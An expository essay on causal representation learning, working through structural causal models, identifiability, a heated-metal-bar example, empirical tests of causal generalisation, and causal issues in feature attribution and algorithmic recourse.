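# Causal representation learning, and whether learned representations can match the causal structure a human reader expects

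## What does it mean for a representation to be causal?

In causal representation learning, a branch of machine learning, researchers try to find the quantities behind raw data, such as the pixels of an image, that affect one another, and to work out which affects which. A photograph of a kitchen is a few million numbers, each giving the brightness of one dot in one colour. A person explaining why a pan is boiling over would mention the heat of the stove and the amount of water in the pan, and would change one of them to stop it, but none of the numbers in the photograph is either quantity. Researchers ask whether a computer can work out such quantities from the dots when nobody has labelled them beforehand.

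A representation is the list of numbers that a model's encoder produces from an input. A decoder does the reverse, turning the list back into something like the input. Engineers often train the two together as an auto-encoder. For example, the encoder might reduce an image of ten thousand pixels to ten numbers, from which the decoder redraws the image, and training adjusts both until the redrawn image differs little from the original. The ten numbers then hold nearly everything needed to redraw the image, but training doesn't determine what each one stands for. A single number might track both the heat of a stove and the time of day. For a representation to be causal, its numbers must stand for quantities that one could in principle change one at a time, with each change having definite effects on the others. Whether a representation is causal therefore depends on what counts as a change.

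### Seeing and doing

In *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021) give the example of umbrellas and rain. Seeing open umbrellas outside is good reason to think that it is raining, but closing them will not stop the rain. A long record of umbrellas and rain on past days is enough to infer one from the other. It does not show what closing the umbrellas would do, because on every recorded day people opened them for the usual reasons. Correlation is also symmetric, so it does not show which causes the other.

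The usual way to write down the missing direction is a structural causal model. It has a set of variables X₁, …, Xₙ and one equation for each:

Xᵢ := fᵢ(PAᵢ, Uᵢ)

PAᵢ stands for the parents of Xᵢ, its direct causes among the other variables. Uᵢ is a noise term for everything outside the model that affects Xᵢ. The noise terms are independent of one another; if two of them rose and fell together, something outside the model would have to be causing both. The sign := is an assignment, as in a computer program, and can't be reversed, so rain appears in the equation for umbrellas but not the other way round. Drawing an arrow from every parent to its child gives the causal graph, which in the standard case has no loops.

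An intervention is an outside change to one of these equations that leaves the others as they were. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) gives the example of a gas grill. The flame depends on the gas level and the igniter, and how well the meat cooks depends on the flame. The gas knob is at its highest setting, so the flame is high and the meat comes out well done. Suppose something holds the flame at low, whatever the gas and the igniter are doing. To represent this, we replace the equation for the flame with "flame = low". The meat now comes out rare, but the knob stays where it was, because the effects of an intervention travel only forward along the arrows.

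### A heated metal bar

One physical example will serve from here on. A metal bar sits in a heater. Its temperature T causes its glow G, by which is meant the light that comes from the bar's place in the apparatus. Most solids begin to glow visibly at around 525 °C and brighten quickly above that. The true curve is steep and bent, but over a narrow range a straight line is good enough. If T and G are both departures from their ordinary values, in convenient units, a simple model is

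T := U_T
G := 3T + U_G

where each noise term is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. U_T covers the vagaries of the heater. U_G covers the surface: soot or oxide can make one bar brighter than another at the same temperature.

The two main kinds of intervention are soft and perfect, and both can be applied to the bar's glow. A soft intervention changes how a variable depends on its causes without removing the dependence. Polished metal radiates less than rough metal, so polishing the bar might change the second equation to G := 2T + U_G, in which temperature still affects glow, but more weakly. A perfect intervention cuts the variable off from its causes. Sliding an opaque sleeve over the bar and fixing a lamp of constant brightness to the outside would do this, making the equation G := 4. Schölkopf and colleagues also list uncertain interventions, in which an equation has changed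 but it is unknown which one.

With the model in hand one can ask three kinds of question, which differ in what one needs to know to answer them.

An associational question is about which values tend to occur together when nobody intervenes. For example, if a bar's glow G is 6.5, what is its temperature T likely to be? In this model, the best guess for T is 0.3 times G, or about 1.95. We can make this estimate from past records of temperature and glow without knowing which causes which.

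An interventional question is about what would happen if somebody acted. If an operator sets a bar's temperature to 1, its glow will be about 3, depending on the state of its surface. If the operator instead uses the lamp to set the glow to 6.5, the bar's temperature will stay at 0 on average. When a glow of 6.5 was only observed, the estimated temperature was 1.95. This difference between setting and observing the glow is a numerical version of the umbrella example.

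A counterfactual question is about what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (Schölkopf and von Kügelgen, 2022) uses the same equations to work out how brightly a bar with temperature 2 and glow 6.5 would have glowed at temperature 1. Temperature accounts for 6 of the 6.5, so this bar's noise term must have been 0.5, meaning its surface is a little brighter than average. With the same noise term, its glow at temperature 1 would have been 3.5. The interventional answer was 3 because it concerned a bar about which nothing was known. Answering a counterfactual question requires the equations themselves, and no experiment can check the answer directly, because the bar cannot be at both temperatures at once. Some statisticians distrust counterfactual answers for that reason.

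### The bar behind two sensors

So far we have taken T and G as given. Suppose now that nobody can measure either one directly, and we have two sensors instead. Sensor 1 sits close to the bar and picks up both heat and light, so its reading is the sum X₁ = T + G. Sensor 2 sits behind a filter and responds only to the glow, so X₂ = G. The bar with temperature 2 and glow 6.5 produces the readings 8.5 and 6.5.

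The mixing function turns causal variables into observations. Here it maps (T, G) to (T + G, G). In general, X = g(S₁, …, Sₙ), where the S are a few causal variables, X may be a great many pixels, and g is usually unknown and highly nonlinear. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen assume that g loses no information, so two different states of the world never produce the same observation. Anyone who knew the bar's mixing function could undo it by subtracting the second reading from the first. The learner is not given that function, or told that temperature exists and drives the glow. It has to recover the variables, the graph that connects them, and ideally the equations from the readings alone. If it succeeds, the encoder inverts the mixing function and the decoder reproduces it.

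The two readings are not suitable as the variables because they cannot be changed separately in the way that causes can. Heating the bar by one unit raises the glow by three, so the readings go up by 4 and 3. Turning up the lamp by one unit raises both readings by 1. Changing sensor 2's reading without changing sensor 1's requires making the bar brighter and cooler by exactly the same amount, which takes two well-matched actions even though only one reading changes.

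Most work on causality does not face this difficulty because the variables are already given. In *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?*, Yao, Huang and colleagues (2025) describe two established kinds of causal analysis. Causal reasoning starts from a known causal graph and calculates the size of effects. Causal discovery starts from data on known variables, such as "temperature" and "glow", and looks for the causal links between them. They propose causal representation learning as a third pillar, in which the variables must be found too. According to *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026), a survey of methods for finding causal graphs, researchers must establish which hidden variables the observations can distinguish before asking which of them causes which.

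Causal and ordinary representation learning place different requirements on the list of numbers. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes both as minimising a task loss plus a penalty. The task loss measures how badly the representation does at some job, such as reconstructing the input, filling in a masked part of it or predicting a label. The penalty pushes the representation towards some desired form. In ordinary representation learning the penalty is absent or generic, for example one that favours lists with many zeros. In causal representation learning it encodes an assumption about causes, for instance that few arrows connect the variables, or that an intervention changes only what is downstream of it. The task loss alone is not enough to find the causal structure. In the bar example, an encoder that copies out the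 two sensor readings allows perfect reconstruction without recovering the temperature or the arrow.

### When is the answer fixed?

Whether any penalty could be enough is a question about identifiability. Something is identifiable if the available data and assumptions fix it, up to a stated set of harmless ambiguities. It is not a matter of having too few measurements. Imagine two people with the same unlimited supply of sensor readings and the same assumptions. If both could fit everything perfectly and still disagree about what the temperature was, then the temperature is not identifiable, and further readings of the same sort will never settle the dispute. (The solutions that the data and assumptions cannot tell apart form an equivalence class.)

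Two ambiguities are usually considered harmless: the learned coordinates may come in any order, and each may have its own scale, as Celsius and Fahrenheit do. In Li and colleagues' strict version, each learned coordinate is a reversible function of exactly one true variable. A looser version requires only that groups of coordinates match groups of variables, and allows any mixing within a group.

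Whether this is harmless depends on how the representation is used. The reversible function may stretch the scale unevenly, so the learned variable is like a thermometer whose marks are at unknown distances. One could use it to tell hotter from cooler, but not to measure how much the glow rises per degree. Yao and colleagues point out that the average effect of one variable on another cannot be determined if either variable is known only in this way. The unknown spacing doesn't matter for a background variable that one only wants to adjust for while studying something else.

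All this assumes that one true set of variables underlies the sensor readings. Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025), in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, think this assumption hides a problem. An intervention is an operation on equations, but people in a laboratory paint bars and turn knobs, so somebody has to decide which action counts as which intervention. Suppose an experimenter paints the bar matt black to raise its glow. A black surface also sheds heat faster, so the bar cools. This appears to contradict the model above, in which an intervention on the glow should not change the temperature. But a defender of the model can always reply that the painter also intervened on the temperature. If an action counts as the intended intervention only when the result agrees with the prediction, then every causal model that fits the undisturbed data passes every test,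 including models with the arrow the wrong way round.

Their remedy is to interpret actions by a rule that doesn't depend on the model. One such rule treats every action as a change to a single variable, so an action that behaves like a change to two is evidence against the model. A representation is then causal, relative to the rule and a list of interventions, if some causal model over its variables correctly predicts what the corresponding actions do. This seems a better definition than "the representation that matches the truth", because it can be tested. However, many representations of the same system can qualify, at different levels of detail. Temperature, for example, summarizes the motion of countless atoms, and such a summary is a causal abstraction if interventions on it give the same results as the matching interventions in the finer model. A representation that is always zero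 also qualifies, trivially. Being causal is therefore not enough to make a representation worth having, and one has to specify what else one wants from it.

A reader of an explanation may want the true variables, meaning the ones in the model that generated the readings. For the bar, that means one coordinate for temperature and another for glow, in any order and on any scale. The reader may also want the true arrows, but getting the variables or the arrows right does not guarantee the other. With undisturbed data from the bar, the equation T := 0.3G plus a little noise fits just as well as the original pair, so one can have both variables and still have the arrow backwards. If the reading of sensor 1 replaces glow, the arrow points the right way, because temperature does cause that reading, but the second variable is a blend.

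The reader may instead want variables that match their own concepts, which even perfect recovery can fail to provide. Blacksmiths call steel "cherry red" at somewhere between 815 and 870 °C, using its color to indicate its temperature. A model that recovered T and G perfectly, with the arrow between them, would give the smith two variables, neither of which matches "cherry red". Their values might not help much either. *Discrete Causal Representation Learning* (2026) notes that when hidden variables are continuous, particular values need not have a stable meaning even if the model is identifiable, because the scale remains free. Concept alignment, the question of whether a learned coordinate can keep the meaning of a person's word, depends on how that person uses the word as well as on the system being modeled.

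## Why did Schölkopf and colleagues argue that machine learning needs causal variables?

Schölkopf and colleagues wanted causal variables mainly to improve prediction, whereas a reader of an explanation may want variables that match their own words. Their 2021 argument was roughly that machine learning predicts well when new data come from the same source as the training data, but often badly when conditions change. Such a change usually affects only one or a few of the mechanisms that produce the data, so a model with a separate part for each mechanism could adapt by replacing only a few parts. But the mechanisms are separate only if we describe the world in the right variables, and raw data do not come in those variables.

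### Prediction under fixed conditions

Most of the theory behind machine learning assumes that data are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each example, in training and afterwards, is a separate draw from one unchanging distribution. Under this assumption one can prove that learning works. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen give a classic result for a program that sorts inputs into two classes. With probability at least 1 − δ,

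error on new data ≤ error on training data + √( [h(log(2m/h) + 1) + log(4/δ)] / m )

Here m is the number of training examples, and h, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, measures how flexible the program is. It is the largest number of points that functions of this kind can split into two classes in every possible way. For h = 10 and δ = 0.05, the square root is about 0.095 with 10,000 examples and about 0.012 with a million, so more data of the same kind brings the two errors closer together.

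The formula has no term for how much the new data differ from the old. If the million examples are photographs of cows in pastures, the bound does not apply to photographs of cows on beaches, and vision systems can fail to recognise those cows.

Acting on a prediction can change the conditions it was based on. Schölkopf and colleagues describe a web shop that sees a customer looking for a laptop rucksack and recommends a laptop. The two purchases are correlated in the sales records, and knowing about either one gives the shop the same amount of information about the other. But people want the rucksack because they already have a laptop, so the recommendation is useless. A recommendation is an intervention, and the sales records show only what people bought without it.

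### Four kinds of model

Schölkopf and colleagues compare four kinds of model by what one can do with them.

| What one can do with it | Statistical model | Causal graphical model | Structural causal model | Mechanistic model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict while conditions stay the same | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Predict after a shift or an intervention | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Answer questions about what would have happened | no | no | yes | yes |
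| Understand the physics better | no | ? | ? | yes |
| Learn the model itself from data | yes | ? | ? | ? |

A mechanistic model is usually a set of differential equations. For the metal bar, the equations would describe how heat spreads through the metal over time, and a person who understands the physics normally has to write them. A causal graphical model has the same arrows as a structural causal model, but instead of an equation and a noise term, it gives each variable a probability distribution for each setting of its parents. It can answer interventional questions about bars in general, but not the counterfactual question about one particular bar, which requires that bar's noise term.

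Only the statistical model has a "yes" for learning from data, and it is also the only one that fails when conditions change. The other models have question marks in the last row because it is unclear how well they can be learned from data. Researchers in causal learning hope to improve on this by using weak, general assumptions instead of relying on an expert.

### Mechanisms that change one at a time

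A mechanism, in this argument, is whatever sets one variable once its direct causes have their values. In terms of probability it is P(Xᵢ | PAᵢ), and the whole distribution is the product of the mechanisms:

P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = P(X₁ | PA₁) × … × P(Xₙ | PAₙ)

According to the *independent causal mechanisms principle*, these factors are autonomous modules that neither influence nor inform one another. Changing one mechanism does not change the others, and knowing some of the mechanisms does not help in working out another. To make the second condition exact, one can write each mechanism as the shortest possible computer program. Two mechanisms are independent if having one program does not help to shorten the other.

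The variables themselves don't have to be independent. The bar's temperature and glow are closely correlated, but we can't learn how hot metal radiates by studying how the heater works.

Schölkopf and colleagues base their *sparse mechanism shift hypothesis* on the idea that changing one causal mechanism does not change the others. They propose that small changes in a distribution tend to come from changes in a few mechanisms, not in all of them at once. This is a conjecture about the world, which they hedge with "tend to" and "usually", and it does not follow from the definition of a causal model.

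Their main example uses weather stations. Altitude affects average temperature, and two countries may have very different altitudes while the physics that links altitude to temperature stays nearly the same. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose that temperature falls by 6.5 °C per kilometre of altitude, and that everything else adds noise with a standard deviation of 2 °C. A flat country and a mountainous country have the same average station altitude, but the standard deviation σ of station altitude is 0.3 km in the flat country and 0.9 km in the mountainous one.

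Anyone predicting temperature from altitude can use the same rule in both countries, with the same typical error of 2 °C. Predicting altitude from temperature is different. The best straight-line rule has the slope

−6.5σ² / (6.5²σ² + 2²)

which is about −0.075 km per degree in the flat country and −0.138 in the mountainous one. If a station is 4 °C colder than average, the best guess is that it sits 0.30 km above average in the first country and 0.55 km above in the second. Someone who took the flat country's rule to the mountains would typically be wrong by 0.49 km, when the right rule would have given an error of 0.29 km.

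The countries differ only in their spread of altitudes. In the causal factorization, P(altitude) × P(temperature | altitude), only the first factor changes. In the reverse factorization, P(temperature) × P(altitude | temperature), both factors change. The spread of temperatures goes from 2.8 to 6.2 °C, and the slope of altitude against temperature changes with it. The slope is −(1 − 4/V)/6.5, where V is the variance of temperature, so anyone who knows the physics could work it out from a list of temperatures alone. A list of altitudes gives no information about how fast the air cools.

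*Phenomenological Causality* (2022) explains why the asymmetry is hard to fake. Someone would have to adjust the cause and the mechanism together in a contrived way to change the effect's distribution while leaving the reverse relation intact. *Causal Discovery in Heterogeneous Environments Under the Sparse Mechanism Shift Hypothesis* (2022) uses this idea to score each candidate graph by how many of its factors change between environments. In the weather station example, the true arrow scores one and the reversed arrow scores two. With data from only one country, both arrows would fit equally well, as they did for the undisturbed bar.

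The half about information can also be tested. If the input causes the label, extra unlabeled inputs should not help a learner, because the distribution of causes contains no information about the mechanism. If the label causes the input, they may help, as the list of temperatures did. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen report that a meta-analysis of published benchmarks supported this. It is some of the better evidence that the principle describes real data and not only textbook examples.

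Mechanisms are not always stable. On a still winter night, cold air sinks into the valleys, and temperature can temporarily rise with altitude. *Curious Causality-Seeking Agents Learn Meta Causal World* (2025) questions the common assumption that an environment has one unchanging causal rule, and replaces the single graph with several, each applying in certain states of the world. Adding wind and cloud as variables could preserve the principle that mechanisms are invariant, but then whether a mechanism counts as invariant depends on which variables the model contains.

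### Why the variables have to be the right ones

Schölkopf and colleagues illustrate the problem with a robot hand and a cube. One finger moves and the cube falls. If the variables are the positions of the fingers and the cube, the intervention directly changes only one of them, and the other changes follow from it. In an image of the same scene, many pixels change at once, and moving the camera or the lamp may change all of them.

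The heated bar gives the same result in numbers. Polishing the bar changes the 3 in its glow equation to a 2 and leaves the mechanism for temperature unchanged. But when the same event is described with the two sensor readings, X₁ and X₂, every factor changes, whichever reading is treated as the cause. If X₁ is treated as the cause, its variance falls from 17 to 10, and the slope for predicting X₂ from X₁ falls from 0.76 to 0.70. If X₂ is treated as the cause, its variance falls from 10 to 5, and the slope for predicting X₁ from X₂ rises from 1.3 to 1.4. A learner that looked for sparse changes among the readings would not find any, so it must find T and G first, or at least at the same time.

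### Encoder, assignments, decoder

Schölkopf and colleagues sketch a three-stage network for doing so in their 2021 paper. An encoder q turns the observation x into the noise terms U₁, …, Uₙ. A middle stage f applies the structural assignments, computing each causal variable from its parents and its noise term. A decoder p turns the causal variables back into an observation. Training adjusts the stages until the output, p(f(q(x))), is close to x.

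For the bar that gave the readings 8.5 and 6.5, a correct encoder would produce the noise terms U_T = 2 and U_G = 0.5. The assignments then give T = 2 and G = 3 × 2 + 0.5 = 6.5, and the decoder returns 8.5 and 6.5. To find out what polishing would do to this bar, we change the 3 in the middle stage to a 2 and rerun the last two stages. An ordinary auto-encoder has no separate middle stage to change, because it merges f and p into one block, in which the causal graph is an unspecified part of the decoder.

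A model can reconstruct its data well even when the middle stage is wrong, so Schölkopf and colleagues propose adding the principle as a constraint. The noise terms should be statistically independent. In addition, the mechanisms should stay the same across problems, only a few of them should change when somebody acts, or each should allow a separate intervention.

They expect this design to help with disentanglement, reuse and planning. Much of the earlier work on disentanglement looked for factors that vary independently, which amounts to assuming a causal graph with no arrows. But a fork and a knife tend to appear together, and a useful representation should still represent them separately, which a graph with arrows allows. An example of reuse is a module that corrects for brightness. Daylight varies in brightness over several orders of magnitude, and learning a separate face recogniser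 for each level would be wasteful when one such module could serve face recognition and every other task. For planning, an agent can use a *world model*, a learned model of how an environment responds to actions, to try out actions before taking them. The model must therefore predict the effects of interventions correctly, including ones the agent has never made.

Schölkopf and colleagues left several questions open. They saw no consensus on which aspects of data reveal causal relations, and they lacked scalable algorithms even for the cases they understood. They did not know under what conditions causal variables can be recovered at all, and they expected the right granularity to depend on the task. They also left to future work compelling evidence that causal representations beat ordinary ones on real tasks, even though better generalisation was the reason for wanting them.

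### Do causal models generalise better in practice?

Some of the same researchers ran an early test in *Systematic Evaluation of Causal Discovery in Visual Model Based Reinforcement Learning* (Ke, Didolkar and colleagues, 2021). They built two toy worlds whose causal graphs they could set. In one, heavier blocks push lighter ones. In the other, changing the colour of one object can change the colours of the objects downstream. They compared ordinary auto-encoders with networks that keep a separate representation for each object, and the networks that also had directed links between objects performed much better as the graphs grew. However, these networks were tested where their assumptions held, because the toy worlds also consisted of separate objects with directed links between them. The researchers also found that models that predicted better were not always more useful for choosing actions.

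Results on real data have been less favorable. In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) studied 16 prediction tasks using tabular data on health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each task had several domains, such as different groups of people, so they could train a model in one and test it in another. They labelled the features' causal roles by hand, using current research. For predicting diabetes, they labelled 4 of the 25 features as causes, including education and former smoking, and 6 others as effects, including high blood pressure.

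In all 16 tasks, models that used every feature were more accurate than models that used only the causes, both in the original domain and in the new one. The causal models also lost at least as much accuracy between domains. Using effects as well as causes improved accuracy in the new domain. Methods designed to learn invariant relationships did no better than standard models trained on the causal features.

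Nastl and Hardt do not think this refutes the theory. The theory guarantees that predicting from the target's direct causes minimises the largest possible error when the features include all of those causes and may shift by any amount while the mechanism for the target stays fixed. Ordinary shifts are milder. High blood pressure, for example, is a good sign of diabetes, and leaving it out loses useful information as long as the link is about as strong in the new group as in the old one. Tables of data also rarely contain every direct cause.

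Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, responded by re-examining three of the datasets with the largest gaps. Many features labelled as causes were among those whose relation to the target shifted most between domains, while the relation hardly changed for many of the other features. They suggest that either the labels were wrong or unmeasured common causes were at work. They also simulated data in which the link between the non-causal features and the target reversed its sign after training. The model with only the causal feature predicted better than the alternative when the sign reversed, but worse when it did not.

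The simulation confirms the theory under the conditions the theory assumes. Nastl and Hardt asked for a real dataset on which the causal methods perform better, and the simulation does not provide one.

### Why not just train a huge model?

Schölkopf and colleagues raise the objection that a big enough network, trained on enough environments and interventions, might generalise without anyone building causes into it. They concede that in the short term, bigger models and datasets often do pass tests of generalisation. But nobody can check beforehand whether the training data are varied enough, and if they aren't, the error on a new kind of shift can be arbitrarily large. They add that every model relies on assumptions to generalise. A causal model makes its assumptions explicit, and where they are true, a learner that ignores them should do worse. Knowledge divided into separate pieces should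 also be easier to reuse in a similar environment.

The point about assumptions is strongest when data are scarce, since a learner with far more data may be able to compensate for assumptions it wasn't given. Capable systems without an explicit causal component were also common by 2026. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (Kori and Russo, 2026) cites Dreamer, an agent that learns a compact internal state from its sensory stream and plans by predicting the outcomes of possible actions. Dreamer handles diverse tasks, although its internal state need not consist of causal variables.

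*Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) compares models with and without a causal graph on matched data. When the models could observe the whole environment, the graph brought no direct gain, even in new conditions. The graph helped when part of the environment was hidden or the layout changed.

Results like these weaken the case for building causal modules into models by hand. But large models may still use causal knowledge that they acquire in training. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, point to a network that had learned only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found a representation of the board inside the network. When they altered that representation, the network's predictions changed to match the altered board.

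### Must a robust agent have learned a causal model?

Richens and Everitt prove that, under certain assumptions, an agent that adapts well to changes in its environment must learn a causal model of it. Their agent observes some variables, makes a decision and receives a utility. Its regret is the expected utility it loses compared with the best possible policy. Each shift in the environment sets a variable to a constant, changes its value by some rule that ignores the other variables, or makes one such change at random. If the agent decides optimally under every such shift, then for almost all environments its decisions determine the causal graph and the probabilities of all the variables that affect its utility. If its regret is small but not zero, they determine an approximate model. The model's errors grow in proportion to the regret, and it may omit arrows for weak causal effects.

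The proof uses the probability at which an agent changes its decision. Suppose an agent can bet that a bar is bright, winning 1 if it is and losing 1 if it is not, or decline and get nothing. It cannot see the bar, but it knows that with probability p an operator has made the bar hot, and that otherwise a cover has made it dark. If a hot bar is bright with probability q, the agent should bet once p × q exceeds one half. If it starts betting at p = 0.625, we can infer that q is 0.8. Repeating this with a cold bar shows whether temperature affects brightness.

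The theorem's assumptions are demanding. The agent must cope with shifts in every variable of the environment, which is far more than Nastl and Hardt's tasks required, so the theorem doesn't conflict with their results. The best decision must depend on the environment. The agent is also told which shift has occurred. This makes its task easier, so an agent that copes without being told needs at least as much knowledge. Finally, the agent's decision must not change the environment in a way that affects its utility, which excludes a robot that pushes a block towards a goal. According to *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026), Ceriscioli and Mohan extended the result in 2025 to sequences of decisions that do affect utility by changing the environment.

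Most importantly, the theorem takes the variables as given. It starts from a set that includes every common cause, and the shifts are changes to those variables. The agent need not observe them all, but anyone extracting the causal model has to know what they are in order to vary them. Richens and Everitt see their result as a justification for causal representation learning, and it does support the claim that robustness requires causal knowledge. But it gives no method for finding temperature and glow in two sensor readings. It also doesn't imply that some coordinate inside the agent stands for temperature, since "learned" here means only that the agent's decisions under all the shifts contain the same information as a causal model. Kori and Russo still list the choice of which variables to represent among the things that work on world models leaves underspecified.

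## Why does causal structure matter for explanations people rely on?

Like Richens and Everitt's agents, people who act on an explanation need to know what will happen when something changes. But an explanation of a model's output can be about either what made the model give that output or what in the world would change the predicted outcome, and the two are easy to confuse.

Suppose a program estimates the temperature of the metal bar from its glow, using the best rule for an undisturbed bar. The glow causes the estimate, so dimming the glow would lower the estimate. But it would not cool the bar, because the glow is an effect of the temperature.

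### What made the model give this output?

Many explanations of single outputs are feature attributions, which divide an output among the inputs. A popular method uses Shapley values, which come from game theory. We start from the model's average output, reveal the inputs one at a time, and record how much the output changes each time. The change for each input depends on the order in which we reveal them, so an input's Shapley value is its average change over all orders. The values add up to the difference between this output and the model's average output.

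This requires deciding what the model's output is when some inputs are still hidden. The usual answer is to average over the hidden inputs, but there are two ways of averaging. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, give an example in which they disagree. A model has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and returns the first one:

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁

In the data the two inputs are always equal, and each value occurs half the time, so the average output is 0.5. When both inputs are 1, the output is 1, so there is a difference of 0.5 from the average to divide between the two inputs.

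One option is to average only over cases that agree with the inputs revealed so far. If we reveal x₂ before x₁, the expected output rises from 0.5 to 1, because x₁ must be 1 as well. If we reveal x₁ first, x₂ adds nothing. The average contribution of x₂ is therefore 0.25, which is half the credit, even though the model ignores x₂. The other option is to average over the hidden inputs as they occur in the whole dataset, regardless of what we have revealed. Revealing x₂ then never changes the expected output, so x₂ gets 0 and x₁ gets the full 0.5.

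Janzing and colleagues argue for averaging over the data as a whole, because this corresponds to intervening on the program. Setting x₂ by hand does not alter x₁, whereas observing x₂ changes what we expect x₁ to be. They distinguish an object's true features from the numbers fed into the program. The true features may cause one another, or may be effects of what the model predicts. Either way, the numbers fed in cause the output, and the calculation needs no other causal knowledge. Attribution is therefore a causal question about the model, even when its inputs do not cause anything in the world.

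The mistake appeared in the theory behind SHAP, a widely used software package for computing Shapley values. Under that theory, the package should average over matching cases. Because this is hard to compute, it averaged over all cases as an approximation. Other researchers then tried to improve the approximation, which in Janzing and colleagues' view took it further from the right answer.

They also compared the two versions on linear models, including 1,000 runs on smartphone motion data. They counted an input's coefficient times its distance from its mean as the correct attribution, and the interventional version came closer to it. I doubt this would persuade anyone who preferred the other version, because in a linear model the interventional formula gives that answer by definition. The example with the ignored input is better evidence.

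Averaging over matching cases answers an associational question, which is sometimes the one that matters. An auditor who suspects that a lender's model uses postcodes as a substitute for race may want to know how well race predicts the model's output, even if race is not an input. The interventional version relies on the model's output for combinations that never occur in the data, such as x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, and a trained model may behave strangely there.

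### What would change the decision?

People who are refused a bank loan usually want to know what they can do about it. Advice on how to reverse such a decision is called algorithmic recourse. A common approach is to give a counterfactual explanation, which is the smallest change in the inputs that would have reversed the decision. *Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) shows why this can be bad advice.

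In their example, a bank lends if

salary + 5 × savings ≥ 225

with everything in thousands of dollars. The applicant earns 75 and has savings of 25, which gives a score of 200. If we change one input and leave the other alone, the salary must reach 100 or the savings must reach 30.

But the people in this example save 30% of their salary, so savings := 0.3 × salary + U, where U is a noise term. Every extra unit of salary adds 1 to the score directly and 5 × 0.3 = 1.5 through savings, so a raise of only 10 is enough to gain the missing 25 points. We can check this with the method we used to work out how brightly one particular bar would have glowed at a lower temperature. This applicant's noise term is 25 − 0.3 × 75 = 2.5. With a salary of 85 and the same noise term, savings are 28, and the score is 85 + 5 × 28 = 225.

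In this example, the advice that ignored causation asked for too much, but such advice can also fail completely. Karimi and colleagues describe a farming team that might be told to move its rice paddy to higher ground. If temperature falls by 1 °C for every 100 metres of elevation, the colder air may cancel the benefit, and the predicted yield may not improve. Karimi and colleagues prove that, apart from special cases, acting on a counterfactual explanation is guaranteed to work only if the inputs a person changes do not affect the other inputs.

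They instead search for the set of interventions that reverses the decision with the least effort, using a structural causal model to work out the consequences. They tried this on German credit data, with an assumed graph and fitted equations. One rejected applicant was a 32-year-old man who wanted $1,938 over 24 months. The counterfactual explanation amounted to waiting six years. With the causal method, he could wait one year and borrow $800 less, which would also shorten the repayment period to 22 months. This took 42% less effort by their measure. Across 50 rejected applicants, following the counterfactual explanations took on average 39% more effort than the causal method with one type of model and 65% more with another.

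These figures are less impressive than they look. The new method looks for the action that requires the least effort according to the same causal model that the researchers used to work out the consequences, so it was very unlikely to do worse. The researchers also measure effort by dividing each change by its range in the data, which assumes that a year of waiting and a smaller loan can then be compared.

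The causal advice is also more fragile. Suppose our applicant would save only 10% of any raise. At a salary of 85, the savings would be 26 and the score 215, so the bank would refuse again. The advice to earn 100, which ignored causation, would have given a score of 237.5. Karimi and colleagues say their method's main limitation is that it needs the true causal model, which people rarely have. They add that ignoring causation doesn't avoid the problem, since it amounts to assuming that the inputs don't affect one another.

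A correct attribution may not help with recourse. An applicant's age may account for most of a refusal, but the applicant cannot become younger. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (2024) proposes scoring each input from 0, if no change to it would lead to approval, to 1, if any change would. The calculation can include the change's effects on other inputs. If every input scores 0, either nothing the applicant does will help or they have to change several things together.

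### Paying off debt or changing address

A change that helps an applicant get a loan may not make them more likely to repay it, which is what the bank cares about. Schölkopf and colleagues imagine a credit score that uses a person's debt and address. A person can raise the score by paying off debt, which probably makes repayment more likely, or by moving to a richer neighbourhood, which probably does not. The researchers suggest that the score would be harder to game if it used only causes of repayment.

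However, in all 16 of Nastl and Hardt's tasks, models that used only causes were less accurate than models that also used other inputs. A lender may reasonably want to keep the address as an input, at least until applicants start to move because the lender uses it.

Recourse advice can stop working when many people follow it. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) describes a company that uses a model to choose whom to interview for programming jobs. Good candidates tend to have a master's degree or a lot of activity on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. A rejected applicant could earn the degree and learn something, or could run a tool that generates GitHub activity every day. If many applicants run the tool, activity stops being a sign of skill. The company then retrains its model on the new data, and the model rejects the people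 who followed the advice.

Karimi and colleagues' method can recommend actions that don't make the applicant more qualified, because it looks for the easiest way to change the decision. If skill causes GitHub activity, faking the activity intervenes only on an effect of skill, so it changes the decision without changing the skill. König and colleagues favour improvement-focused recourse, which looks for the easiest action that would probably make the applicant qualified.

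They compared the methods in five artificial settings and one based on college admissions data, where the model predicted first-year grades. They simulated applicants following the advice, retrained the model, and then had the applicants reapply. In the college setting, acceptance fell by nearly 80% for applicants who had followed either a counterfactual explanation or Karimi and colleagues' kind of advice. It did not fall in any setting for those who had followed improvement-focused advice. The researchers had made it easier to change the effect than the cause, so the 80% drop applies when gaming the model is easier than improving and everyone games it.

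Even advice to change a real cause can stop working. König and colleagues construct a case in which a degree makes people more likely to be qualified. Among people who already have one, 55% are qualified. The model rejects only people with neither a degree nor any GitHub activity. These people all have low "autonomy", an unobserved trait that also affects qualification. If they all get degrees, only about 18% become qualified. Once they make up a fifth of the new training data, the retrained model rejects everybody with a degree, including those it used to accept. König and colleagues prove that this can't happen under certain assumptions, for example if the unobserved influences are drawn afresh before people reapply.

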